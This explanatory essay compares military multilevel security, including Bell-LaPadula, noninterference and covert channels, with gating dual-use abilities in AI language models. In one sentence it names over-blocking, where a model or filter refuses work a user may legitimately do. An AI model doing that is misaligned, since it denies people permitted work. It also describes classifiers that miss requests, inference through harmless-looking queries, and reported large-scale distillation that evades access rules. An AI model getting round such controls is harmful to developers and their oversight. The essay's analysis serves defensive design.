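# Lessons from multilevel security and mandatory access control for gating AI capabilities

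## Multilevel security and the gating of AI abilities

Multilevel security is the practice of keeping information at different levels of secrecy on one computer system that people with different permissions use at the same time. It grew out of American military computing in the late 1960s. The mechanism most closely tied to it is mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets the rules, the system applies them to every request, and neither users nor data owners can switch them off. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 survey of the field, concludes that such systems rarely gave military and intelligence services the security they wanted, and that high costs and a small market kept the technique out of commercial products.

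Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, serves many people at once, and some of its knowledge is much more sensitive than the rest. A hospital virologist and an anonymous stranger can type the same question. A developer that wants the model to answer only the virologist has to decide who may have which information, and then enforce that decision. People working on military computing spent decades on both tasks, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

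### Users, documents and labels

In access control, a subject asks for access to a protected object. The subject is a person or a program running on a person's behalf, and the object is something like a file or a record. Each carries a label made up of a level and a set of compartments. Levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and reflect how much damage disclosure would do. NIST, the US standards agency, defines compartments as nonhierarchical groupings that control access more finely than levels alone. A subject's clearance is the highest label the subject is approved to read.

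Suppose a defence ministry keeps four documents on one machine, uses two compartments named Cipher and Reactor, and has three users.

| User and clearance | Supply schedule (Secret) | Cipher manual (Secret, Cipher) | Reactor drawing (Secret, Reactor) | List of broken codes (Top Secret, Cipher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (Top Secret, Cipher) | yes | yes | no, lacks the compartment | yes |
| Ben (Secret, Cipher and Reactor) | yes | yes | yes | no, level too low |
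| Chloe (Top Secret, Cipher and Reactor) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table is based on a relation called dominance. A label with level *l* and compartments *C* dominates a label with level *m* and compartments *D* exactly when *l* is at least as high as *m* and *C* includes everything in *D*. A user may read a document only if the user's clearance dominates the document's label. Neither Ana's clearance nor Ben's dominates the other, because she lacks Reactor and his level is lower. The labels form a lattice, a partial ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both (the join) and a highest label that both dominate (the meet). For Ana and Ben, the join is Top Secret with both compartments, which is Chloe's clearance, and the meet is Secret with Cipher. Each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels, so four levels give 16 labels with two compartments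 and 4,096 with ten.

Besides dominance, access requires a need-to-know, meaning that the reader's task requires the information. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), an early official study of the problem, treats clearance and need-to-know together as the necessary and sufficient conditions for access. The current federal wording, which NIST's *need-to-know* entry takes from an executive order, requires an official determination that the recipient needs specific information for a lawful and authorized government function. If Chloe's job is ordering supplies, she should read only the first of the four documents, whatever her clearance.

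### Who sets the rules

On an ordinary office computer, the owner of a file decides who else may open it, which is called discretionary access control. The US Department of Defense (1985), in the evaluation standard known as the Orange Book, contrasted this with mandatory control, in which the system compares the subject's clearance with the object's label and the owner cannot override the result. The standard required both. Mandatory control enforced clearance, while need-to-know was left to discretionary control because someone has to judge what a colleague's work requires, which comparing labels cannot do.

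Discretionary control can fail even when owners are careful, because a program that Ana runs acts with Ana's permissions. Cryptosmith describes a word processor with a hidden function that copies each user's private files into the directory of the program's author. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. If Ana opens a document with it, the hidden function can read the list of broken codes, since she can, and write a copy into a Secret file that Ben can open, without Ana breaking any rule or noticing. Mandatory control stops the copy because the system checks labels when a program writes as well as when it reads. This rule is central to the Bell-LaPadula model, the best-known formal statement of multilevel security.

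None of this mattered much while each computer served people with the same clearance. The traditional method was to isolate the whole machine in a guarded room. Later systems shared one expensive processor among many users, some at distant terminals. The Defense Science Board's task force thought it unwise, for the time being, to let uncleared users on unprotected lines share a machine with cleared users handling classified files. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, that the threat from inside disappears by definition if everyone on the system holds the highest clearance, but that once clearances differ, the designers have to reckon with a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs.

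The Air Force was already paying to avoid that situation. It bought separate computers for separate levels, ran classified jobs at night after disconnecting terminals, and cleared staff for secrets they would never use. Anderson estimated that these practices cost about $100 million a year, out of roughly $347 million spent on data processing. This rough estimate rests on the panel's guess that they raised the cost of an average system by 40 percent. The evidence against patching existing systems was more direct. After testers broke into one large system, its user and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

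The study's remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks every access by every subject to every object. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. One operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

### What a language model holds

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text, cut into words and pieces of words, and its output is a set of probabilities for the next piece. Dozens of layers transform the input using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, so nobody enters facts one at a time. To answer a question, the model generates a piece of text, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

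Whatever the model has learned is therefore in the weights, though not as separate records. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain for lawyers that the weights store statistical relationships in a form unlike a familiar database. The process that turns them into text is often probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers. Yet researchers have got some models to reproduce passages of copyrighted books word for word, which Lemley and Cooper take as evidence that the weights encode those passages in some form. A model can thus contain information even when no one can point to a record of it.

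In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how far a single fact spreads across a model's layers, using two openly available models with about eight billion weights each. They gave a model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name before the model would answer "German". For the remaining layers, they substituted the activity that the model produced when the prompt named Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", those layers were unnecessary. In their illustration, the search keeps layer 4 and skips to layer 8. Most facts needed more than one layer, and most had at least one alternative set of layers, usually larger and deeper in the network, that also gave the right answer.

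Other work supports this. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports earlier findings that a model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per weight and that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adds that recall depends on the form of the question, so a model may state a fact when asked one way but not when the question is paraphrased, and that editing a fact often fails to change the model's answers to related questions.

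*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reports candidate "entity cells", individual neurons in early layers that respond to one person or place across different spellings and languages. The effect was clear in one of seven models and weaker in the other six. Even where the effect holds, such a cell seems more like a way to reach what the model has learned about a name than the place where that knowledge is stored, and a name involves much less knowledge than a field such as virology.

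Labeling is the first real difference between a model and the ministry's computer. The Department of Defense required systems to be able to label every object reliably, which is easy when the object is a file. A model's file contains all its weights, so a label on it would cover the model's knowledge of cookery along with its knowledge of virology, and nobody yet has a dependable way to isolate either one within the weights.

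### Where a developer can control access

Much of what developers would like to restrict is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, the steps for finding an exploitable flaw in a program are largely the same whether the finder means to repair it or to break in. Few people outside an intelligence service have a legitimate reason to read its classified list of agents, but a great many have legitimate uses for dual-use knowledge, and much of it is already in textbooks. Access decisions therefore depend more on the user's identity and purpose than they do for classified documents, and less on the subject matter. This means relying mostly on something like need-to-know, the part of multilevel security that was left to human discretion.

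A developer can limit a model's abilities at several points from training to use. The earliest is data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but this withholds the knowledge from every user of that model, including the virologist.

After training, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's other checks. It might also build the network so that the part carrying some ability switches off for some users. This is a gate in the strict sense because the ability becomes unavailable inside the network. But closing one path to a fact may leave another open, as with the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found. Steering the knowledge into a chosen part during training will probably work better than searching for it afterwards.

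A user's account is the closest equivalent of a clearance. The developer checks who is asking and serves different users differently, as current verified-access programmes for cybersecurity work do. The account check usually has to be paired with a classifier, a second model that detects sensitive requests by scoring questions and draft answers, and blocks the ones it classes as forbidden. The classifier withholds the output but leaves the ability in place, so the model can still answer a question that the classifier misses.

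The last point of control is the set of tools available to an agent, a model that acts through other software by running code, searching files or sending messages. Withholding a tool limits what the model can do but has little effect on what it can tell the user. For example, an agent without a network connection may still describe an attack on a server but cannot launch one.

These controls meet Anderson's three conditions to different degrees. An account check or a tool permission is ordinary software, and engineers can keep it short enough to verify. A classifier can examine every exchange, which meets the second condition, but it is a trained network, and no test could cover all the texts a user might send. It is also added to a finished system, the kind of repair the 1972 panel distrusted. It can still be useful, because a developer may accept a leak rate that an air force would not.

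In AI, a "capability" is something a model can do, but in computer security it is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants a right to use it. Here, "ability" refers to the first and "capability token" to the second, except in names and quotations.

Multilevel systems had three problems that good labels did not solve, and each may recur in AI models. A covert channel is a route that carries information but was not intended for communication, and a model's output might contain such routes that filters do not check. The inference problem arises when a user deduces protected information from permitted answers, which someone might do to a model through a series of requests that each look harmless. Over-classification means marking information as secret, or more secret, without sufficient reason. Its likely counterpart in AI is over-blocking, in which a model or its filter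 refuses work the user may legitimately do.

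## The Bell-LaPadula model and the rule against writing down

Labels determine who may read a file, but not what a program may do with the contents afterwards. The most influential early answer to that second question came from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, where an Air Force project on the mathematics of secure computers began in 1972, according to a report abstract on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system. David Elliott Bell was told only to produce a mathematical model of computer security, according to a summary of one of his talks by CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre. He and Leonard LaPadula finished a first report within about a year. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) used general systems theory to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. Two more volumes followed that year, and in 1975 a fourth applied the model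 to Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had started in 1965 and Honeywell later sold.

The Bell-LaPadula model covers only part of what people ordinarily mean by "secure." *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (Bell, 1988) explains that the word was too imprecise to work with, so Bell and LaPadula defined three parts of the everyday idea and left the rest for later.

### Three properties

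The Bell-LaPadula model treats a computer as a series of states. Each state records who currently has what kind of access to which objects, along with the labels and a table of permissions. The two basic kinds of access are observing an object and altering it. Reading only observes, appending only alters, and writing, in the model's sense, does both.

Let clear(s) be the clearance of subject s, cur(s) the label at which s is currently working, and label(o) the label of object o. Read ≥ as "dominates". clear(s) must dominate cur(s). A state is secure if the three properties below hold. Rushby (1986) restated the first two in modern notation in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, and the third follows Bell.

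- Simple security property: if s can observe o, then clear(s) ≥ label(o).
- Star property: for every untrusted s, if s can observe o, then cur(s) ≥ label(o), and if s can alter o, then label(o) ≥ cur(s).
- Discretionary property: if s has access of kind x to o, then the permission table lists x for s and o.

The simple security property is the dominance rule that governed the ministry's four documents, and the discretionary property is a rough version of need-to-know. The star property, which was the new idea, implies that if an untrusted subject can observe one object and alter another, the second object's label dominates the first's, so information can only move up. An untrusted subject can both read and change a file only if it works at exactly the file's label.

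The star property stops the Trojan horse in Ana's word processor. If she works at her full clearance, the hidden function can read the list of broken codes but cannot write to a plain Secret file that Ben can open. If she works at plain Secret, the function can write to that file but cannot read the list.

Bell and LaPadula also proved what they named the Basic Security Theorem. If the first state is secure, and every rule for changing the state keeps a secure state secure, then every reachable state is secure. The proof is a short induction, and Rushby found the results so obvious in his notation that he only sketched the proofs. He also pointed out their unstated assumption that the hardware confines each operation to the recorded accesses.

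### Why the rule is aimed at programs

Governments investigate people before giving them security clearances, but they do not investigate the word processors those people use. *Multilevel Security*, a 2007 textbook chapter by Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 study), describes several ways a bad program can reach secret files. An uncleared user can leave a Trojan horse where an administrator with a Secret clearance will run it. An enemy agent can take a job at a software company and add code to a product that the military later buys. An ordinary bug can also copy data to the wrong place.

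The star property does less against a disloyal person. It stops Ana from pasting a secret into a lower file, but she can memorize the secret, log out, log in again as unclassified and type it. Tom Van Vleck, who helped build the multilevel features of Multics, makes this point in a note to Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*. A program runs only inside the machine, so apart from covert channels it can leak secrets only into objects that the system lets it alter. Blocking that route was worthwhile because a program can copy thousands of files before its user notices.

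The rule applies to files regardless of what their contents mean. Rushby quotes Bell and LaPadula as expecting the model to provide "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself".

*Multics Security Model* (Tague and Margulies, 1985) matthe finished Multics system to the Bell-LaPadula model piece by piece. Multics had eight levels and eighteen categories, its word for compartments, which allowed more than two million labels. When a process first referred to a segment, the basic unit of storage, software compared their labels, checked the segment's permission list and wrote the result into a descriptor. The hardware then enforced that descriptor on every later reference. If someone edited the permission list, the software cancelled the descriptor and worked out the access again. A process could send a message to another process only if the receiver's label dominated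 the sender's.

The model was also useful for finding mistakes. Neumann recalls that he and a colleague checked the specifications of KSOS, a secure version of Unix, against Bell-LaPadula and found problems with about 16 of the 34 kernel commands. The developers eventually fixed most of them.

### Combining information, and the high-water mark

Programs rarely just copy files. They merge, summarize and calculate, and the result needs a label too. Dorothy Denning dealt with this in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of security classes, a relation that states which class may flow into which, and an operator, ⊕, for combining classes. Under a few mild assumptions the classes form a lattice and ⊕ is the join. For military labels this means

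(l, C) ⊕ (m, D) = (the higher of l and m, C ∪ D).

If a program computes b from inputs a₁ to aₙ, the flow is safe only if label(b) ≥ label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ). Denning also counted indirect flows. For example, the instruction "if the secret number is zero, set y to 1" does not copy the secret number into y, but anyone who reads y learns something about it.

ADEPT-50, an older time-sharing system for IBM mainframes, had already used a similar idea. It gave every user, terminal, job and file a security profile made of sets. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* explains that it used sets because a computer can take their unions and intersections quickly. ADEPT-50's policy, from 1967–8, was a version of the high-water mark. A session starts with a low label. Each time it reads something more sensitive, its label rises to the join of the two labels, and new files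 take the session's current label.

Suppose the ministry's word processor has one shared dictionary, initially Unclassified, to which anyone can add names that the spelling checker does not know. Ana reads the list of broken codes, which raises her session to Top Secret with Cipher, and then tries to add the name of a cipher machine. The star property with fixed labels would block the addition. A high-water mark that also applies to files would allow it but raise the dictionary to Top Secret with Cipher, so Ben could no longer read the dictionary and his spelling checker would stop working. If Chloe later added a word after reading the Reactor drawing, the dictionary's label would gain Reactor, and Ana could no longer read it either.

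Each step is correct, because the system cannot tell whether a new word is a secret. But the dictionary's label never comes down again, even though nearly all its words are harmless. Ross Anderson reports the same drift in real systems, where without care everything ends up in the highest compartment, or the system breaks up into thousands of tiny compartments that cannot communicate. A session whose label rises can also lose access to its own temporary files halfway through a job. Designers of one family of workstations tried labels that rose more slowly, but these missed some malicious flows.

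### Trusted subjects

Real work requires moving some information to a lower classification. An intelligence analyst has to turn Top Secret sources into a Secret report for officers in the field. In a statement that Neumann prints, Steve Lipner, who managed several multilevel projects, gives the more everyday example of someone who gets a highly classified message and wants to send a less classified reply.

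The model exempts a set of trusted subjects from the star property, though the simple security property still binds them. Bell traces trusted subjects to MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix, whose builders found the original star property too simple for practical use. The standard example is a word processor that helps an analyst clean a Top Secret document for release at Secret. Checking the visible text is not enough, since a virus could have hidden data inside a satellite photograph. Some downgrading programs therefore compress images, discarding detail, and strip and reformat text.

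Bell-LaPadula doesn't help in judging whether such a trusted program is safe, because its theorem covers only untrusted subjects. The number of trusted subjects also tends to grow. Steven Bellovin, another contributor to Neumann's report, tried to build a multilevel system for sensitive internal data at AT&T and gave up. The system needed guards everywhere to move material between levels, and he didn't believe that so many guards, written by so many people, would all be correct.

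Sybard Suite, a British product that applies a high-water mark to ordinary Windows programs, relaxes the rule against writing down by letting users put any label they like on their output. If the new label is lower, the user has to confirm the release through a screen that other software cannot imitate, and the system logs the release. One of its designers told Ross Anderson that they could not stop someone leaking the order of battle to a newspaper, and only wanted to be sure of arresting the right person.

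### System Z

In 1987 John McLean criticized the model using an imaginary system called System Z. Its only rule is that when a subject makes a request, the system lowers every object and every subject's working label to the bottom of the lattice, then gives every subject every kind of access to every object. The resulting state satisfies all three properties, and nobody is reading above their clearance because no object is labeled above anyone's clearance. McLean concluded that the model was inadequate.

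Ross Anderson sums up Bell's reply as a complaint that System Z cheats, since changing labels is not a valid operation. But in his paper Bell also conceded that System Z meets the model's definition of security. He denied that this was a flaw, because the definition was never presented as covering everything people mean by the word. Adding tranquility, a principle already in the 1973 report, rules System Z out. Under strong tranquility, objects' labels never change after the start. Under weak tranquility, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. Multics followed the weak form, so a label stayed the same unless someone with special privilege changed it or the object went back to the system, usually by deletion.

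Bell also argued that some systems need McLean's rule. Forward observers, for example, carry equipment that must destroy its secrets when capture is near. It overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files Unclassified. In the model, this is indistinguishable from System Z. Landwehr (1981) had already written in a survey of formal models that designers must first decide what "secure" means for their own needs, and Bell's defence makes essentially the same point.

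McLean seems right about the practical danger. Anyone who can change labels can undo the whole scheme without violating any of the three properties, because each property applies to only one state at a time. Bell partly concedes this by proposing tranquility, which is a rule about changes between states.

### A stricter definition

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference in 1982. Their definition ignores files and labels inside the machine and looks only at what users do and see. Let α be a sequence of actions by all users, and let out(α, u, c) be what user u sees on giving command c after that sequence. Let purge(α, u) be the same sequence without the actions of anyone whose label u's label does not dominate. The system has noninterference if

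out(α, u, c) = out(purge(α, u), u, c)

for every α, u and c. Whatever the more highly cleared users did, u sees exactly what u would have seen if they had done nothing.

Noninterference catches leaks that the star property can miss. Suppose a Top Secret user has created a file named "agents" and an uncleared user tries to create one with the same name. If the system refuses, the uncleared user learns that the file exists. The refusal violates noninterference even though nobody has read or written anything improperly.

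Noninterference can also be too strict. Ross Anderson gives the example of secret and unclassified machines on one local network, with the secret machines encrypting their traffic. The unclassified machines can see that traffic is passing, so noninterference fails even if the encryption is perfect. Nondeducibility, which David Sutherland proposed as an alternative in 1986, requires only that low users cannot deduce anything about high inputs with certainty. The encrypted network meets this requirement, but so does a system whose low users can guess a secret with 99 percent confidence. Either property can fail when engineers connect two systems that each have it.

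### Does multilevel security do harm?

Ross Anderson's main complaint is that people often use these ideas where they are "ineffective or even harmful", because of vested interests and momentum. He writes that this contributes to the failure of large public projects. One example is the Royal Air Force's stores system, a ten-year, £500 million project. It had to handle boot polish and nuclear bombs at different levels, so the builders made two databases joined by a one-way link. When the classification rules eased after the Cold War, almost all the Secret information turned out to be static, such as operating manuals, and the RAF put it on a CD locked in a safe. Anderson also cites an Air Force survey in which many multilevel systems were running with their multilevel features unused.

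A stores project that ran into trouble could have failed for other reasons, and he says himself that its requirements kept changing. Bellovin objects to the policy itself. A hospital's website has to protect each patient's records from every other patient, and doing that with labels would require a compartment for every person. Most organizations need to control flows between people at the same level, and a rule about flows between levels does little for them. Lipner agrees that commercial policies differ from the government's. He cancelled one of the most advanced multilevel projects, at Digital Equipment, for lack of customers.

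Defenders of multilevel systems mostly answer that nobody has yet built one properly. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) revisited their break-in tests of Multics, which had found serious weaknesses, and still judged it more secure than other systems of its day or of 2002. Neumann blames earlier failures on incomplete requirements and untrustworthy hardware. Rushby had also noticed the assumption that hardware could be trusted. Neumann thinks new processors with built-in memory protection could support modest multilevel systems in tightly controlled settings, and describes himself as a "conservative optimist". Even Ross Anderson allows that Bell-LaPadula and its counterpart for integrity are the simplest security policies known.

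Better hardware would address the complaint that these systems were insecure or slow. It would not help Bellovin's hospital, where the policy is wrong for the job no matter how well the machine enforces it. Having the wrong policy is the more important problem for AI developers, because a policy that only lets information flow upward is a poor fit for a chatbot.

### A model with two compartments

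Suppose a developer trains a language model on public text and two restricted collections, one labeled (Secret, {biology}) and the other (Secret, {cyber}). The training program reads all of this data and writes the weights. Denning's rule assigns the weights the join of the input labels, (Secret, {biology, cyber}). When the model runs, it is an untrusted subject with that label, and each user's screen is an object with that user's label. The star property lets the model write to a screen only if the user's label dominates the model's.

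A virologist with clearance for (Secret, {biology}) therefore gets no answer, even to questions unrelated to biology. She can still send questions, because Bell-LaPadula allows writing up. Multilevel systems have always had trouble with messages that go up and get no acknowledgment, and Ross Anderson quotes a former NSA chief scientist who compared it to prayer. A conversation requires messages in both directions, which Bell-LaPadula allows between untrusted subjects only when their labels are equal.

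One solution is to train several models on the public text and add restricted material only where a model's label allows it.

| User's clearance | Public model (Unclassified) | Biology model (Secret, {biology}) | Cyber model (Secret, {cyber}) | Joint model (Secret, {biology, cyber}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | yes | no | no | no |
| Secret, {biology} | yes | yes | no | no |
| Secret, {cyber} | yes | no | yes | no |
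| Secret, {biology, cyber} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Here "yes" means the user may see the model's answers. A user whose clearance is higher than the model's label would first have to open a session at that label to hold a two-way conversation with the model.

This is secure and expensive for the same reasons that separate computers were. The developer pays for the public part of the training four times. With ten compartments at one level, a model for every combination would require 1,024 models. If each restricted model had only one compartment, eleven models would be enough, but no model could draw on two restricted fields at once.

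The other option is to keep the joint model and make a classifier the trusted subject. It reads each draft answer at (Secret, {biology, cyber}) and releases those it classifies as fit for the user's label. This is roughly what developers do now when they put a filter in front of a model, and in Bell-LaPadula's terms it makes security depend entirely on the exempt program. An analyst who cleans a report can see which source each paragraph came from, but the classifier has only the finished text, which doesn't show whether a sentence came from a secret file or a school textbook. The analyst also releases only a few documents a week, while the classifier would have to check every answer to every user below the join, so an exception that the designers of the 1970s meant for special cases would apply to nearly all the traffic.

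The developer could also just relabel the weights Unclassified. Every check would then pass, as in System Z, and nothing would be any safer.

Noninterference gives a sharper test of these options. It requires a user's answers to have the same probabilities as if the developer had left out all the training material above that user's label. The separate models pass, provided that nothing else connects them. The joint model behind a classifier almost certainly fails, because the restricted documents helped to set the weights behind every answer. That failure may not matter much, since a slight change in the wording of a recipe hardly gives anyone a usable secret. A developer who wanted to allow such harmless influence would need a weaker standard, but a weaker standard can easily let too much through, as nondeducibility does.

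### Where the comparison breaks down

The weights are like the ministry's dictionary, because one restricted document among billions of public ones raises the label of the whole file. An administrator could find Ana's word in the dictionary and delete it, but nobody can yet reliably find and remove what one document added to the weights.

The join can also be too low. It records where information came from, which is a poor guide to how dangerous dual-use knowledge is. A model trained entirely on public papers gets the label Unclassified, even if it has learned to combine them into something dangerous. Ross Anderson mentions the same problem in ordinary computing, where an unclassified program working on unclassified data can produce a classified result. This was a nuisance for the military, but it is close to the normal case for AI developers. They would have to label what the model can do,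 probably by testing it, and Bell-LaPadula has no procedure for assigning labels that way.

The rules fit better where the objects are still separate. Metere (2026) applies them to the data that an AI assistant handles in *enclawed*, a modified version of OpenClaw, which is an open-source program that connects one user's assistant to chat services, language models and add-on modules. Metere compared seven access-control models and chose Bell-LaPadula, mainly because hospitals, banks and defence contractors worry about disclosure first and already sort their data into tiers. The lattice is also simple to compute. Each label has a numerical rank, a set of compartments and a set of release restrictions. Ranks and compartments determine dominance in the usual way, and combined data takes the join of its sources' labels. For example, if an assistant summarizes a Confidential contract together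 with a Restricted patient file, the summary is Restricted and cannot go out through a Confidential channel.

Organizations can choose one of five ready-made sets of levels or write their own. The "open" set only warns about violations. The strict set, "enclaved", blocks outside connections that are not on an approved list, loads only modules with valid signatures, and is meant to run with language models on local machines. The code passes all 356 of the project's own tests, 95 of which imitate attacks. Metere states that the software is not a certification. The software scans text for sensitive content with a thin layer of keywords and patterns, and Metere leaves deeper judgments about content to other tools.

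None of this affects what the language model learned in training. enclawed also assumes a single user who holds the organization's highest applicable clearance. The Air Force was paying for a similar arrangement in 1972, in which everyone on the machine was cleared for everything on it. This assumption leaves out the case where the virologist and the stranger share one model.

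## Covert channels in secure systems and in models

The star property stops the hidden function in Ana's word processor from writing to a file that Ben can open. The function could still do something else that Ben's programs can detect, such as keeping a shared printer busy. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave such covert channels their name in the same year that Bell and LaPadula published their first report.

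Lampson described a commercial setting in which a customer gives confidential data to another party's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that party. He called this the confinement problem. He noted that a program that does its job badly produces wrong results that reveal the problem, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing to the owner's files or sending the owner a message. Others are less so. The program could encode data in its bill, since the owner has to get a copy, or vary how hard it works the machine so that another program notices the slowdown. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

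- Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the confined program can change and an outside program can read.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, carry extra information inside a message that the program is supposed to send.
- Covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never meant to carry information.

Later writers also count storage channels as covert, and treat the bill as a case of hiding information in a permitted message. Ross Anderson's *Multilevel Security* gives an example of how a real bill can reveal a secret. A modern wiretap works like a conference call with a silent extra party, so the phone company must take care not to charge the target for the conference call.

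The surest remedy is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson thought this impractical because even a request to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed masking, where the customer determines in advance everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program to a set pace. If masking took too many resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit how much each channel carried. The US government later adopted this approach of limiting leakage.

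### Storage and timing channels

The 1985 Orange Book defines two types of covert channel. In a storage channel, one program changes stored data and another reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine, and another gets information from the resulting change in response time.

The ministry's printer can illustrate both kinds of channel. Suppose Ana's program either takes the printer or leaves it free, and Ben's program then asks for it. If Ben's program is told either "free" or "busy", the printer is a storage channel that carries one bit per request. If the reply is always "free" but its delay depends on what Ana's program is doing, the printer is a timing channel. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish the two by whether the receiver sees different responses or the same response at different times.

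Everything in the example works properly. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working as it should, so fixing bugs does not remove them. They matter because untrusted programs can use them; Ana does not need one. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, writes that they do not matter much under purely discretionary control, because a Trojan horse there can copy the file instead.

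### Find, measure, limit and audit

In its higher classes, the Orange Book required developers to search for covert channels and to determine the maximum bandwidth of each one they found. Gligor's guide, which the government's National Computer Security Center published to explain the requirement, includes a simple estimate:

B = b / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T꜀)

Here b is the number of bits per signal, usually one. Tₛ is the time the sender needs to set the signal, Tᵣ is the time the receiver needs to read it, and T꜀ is the time the machine takes to switch between the two programs. In one worked example, the three times are 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, which gives about 47 bits per second. Another channel, which relied on slow directory operations, carried only 0.57 bits per second. The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that no other program is running.

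*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, gave developers a rough idea of what covert channel bandwidths were acceptable. It treated more than 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the day ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data that fast. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The guideline also called for systems to be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

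What these rates mean depends on the size of the secret.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Encryption key | 128 | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 characters of text | 8,000 | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Book of a million characters | 8 million | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

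A covert channel carrying 1 bit per second would have been a very slow way for a spy to copy whole files, while a language model's ordinary answer delivers 1,000 characters in a few seconds.

### Why designers accepted small leaks

Covert channels come from sharing, and sharing was the reason for having one computer instead of several. A designer can remove a channel by giving each security level its own fixed portion of memory, but then some portions sit idle while others run short. Other fixes have only minor drawbacks. Many systems numbered new processes in order, so one program could tell whether another had just started a process, and assigning the numbers at random nearly closed that channel. Another method, "fuzzy time", made the clock that programs could see less precise, and Gligor reports that it slowed one system by 5 to 6 percent.

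Other fixes made systems less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang analyzed a database in which a low-clearance user's update goes through only if every higher-clearance user's copy accepts it. The low-clearance user can see a refusal, so a higher-clearance user can use it to send a bit down. The system could hide this signal by making users refuse at random, but honest updates would then fail as well. With 15 users who each refuse with probability p, an honest update needs 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average. At p = 0.1, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and the average update takes almost five attempts instead of one. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that designers could never entirely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems.

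Auditing was less demanding but also less effective. Gligor explains that audit records generally cannot reveal what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first, and that innocent programs use many of the same operations. The Orange Book required that a system be able to audit these channels but did not require anyone to do it.

### A model's answers and shared machines

Lampson wanted to protect the customer's data from the program's owner. An AI developer that restricts an ability has the opposite problem, because the secret is in the owner's model and the customer may be the one who should not get it. The answers the customer pays for are an overt channel, with far more bandwidth than the Orange Book treated as acceptable for a covert one. If a model explains something forbidden in plain words, the filter has failed, and no covert channel is involved.

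Masking does not help much here, because it would require the answer to be determined by something other than the restricted knowledge. That is close to requiring noninterference, which a joint model behind a classifier almost certainly does not satisfy. One of Lampson's conditions, that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, is easier to meet because a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. A service that saves conversations, or later trains on them, loses that protection.

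Traditional timing channels can arise when many users share one service. Their requests run on the same processors, and the service may cache earlier results to avoid repeating work. If one user's activity changes how quickly another gets a reply, the second user may learn something about the first. The remedies are the same as in older systems, chiefly separate caches and machines for separate groups, and they reduce efficiency in the same way. But these leaks mostly expose what other users have typed, which is a privacy problem, and reveal little of what the model knows about virology.

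### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. It can transfer an ability without anyone copying the teacher's weights or hiding anything in the text, even when the developer was willing to give each answer.

The practice became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They said this had taken millions of requests, many sent through resellers that hid their origin, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the scale of the extraction, the evasion of access rules and the copying of restricted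 functions.

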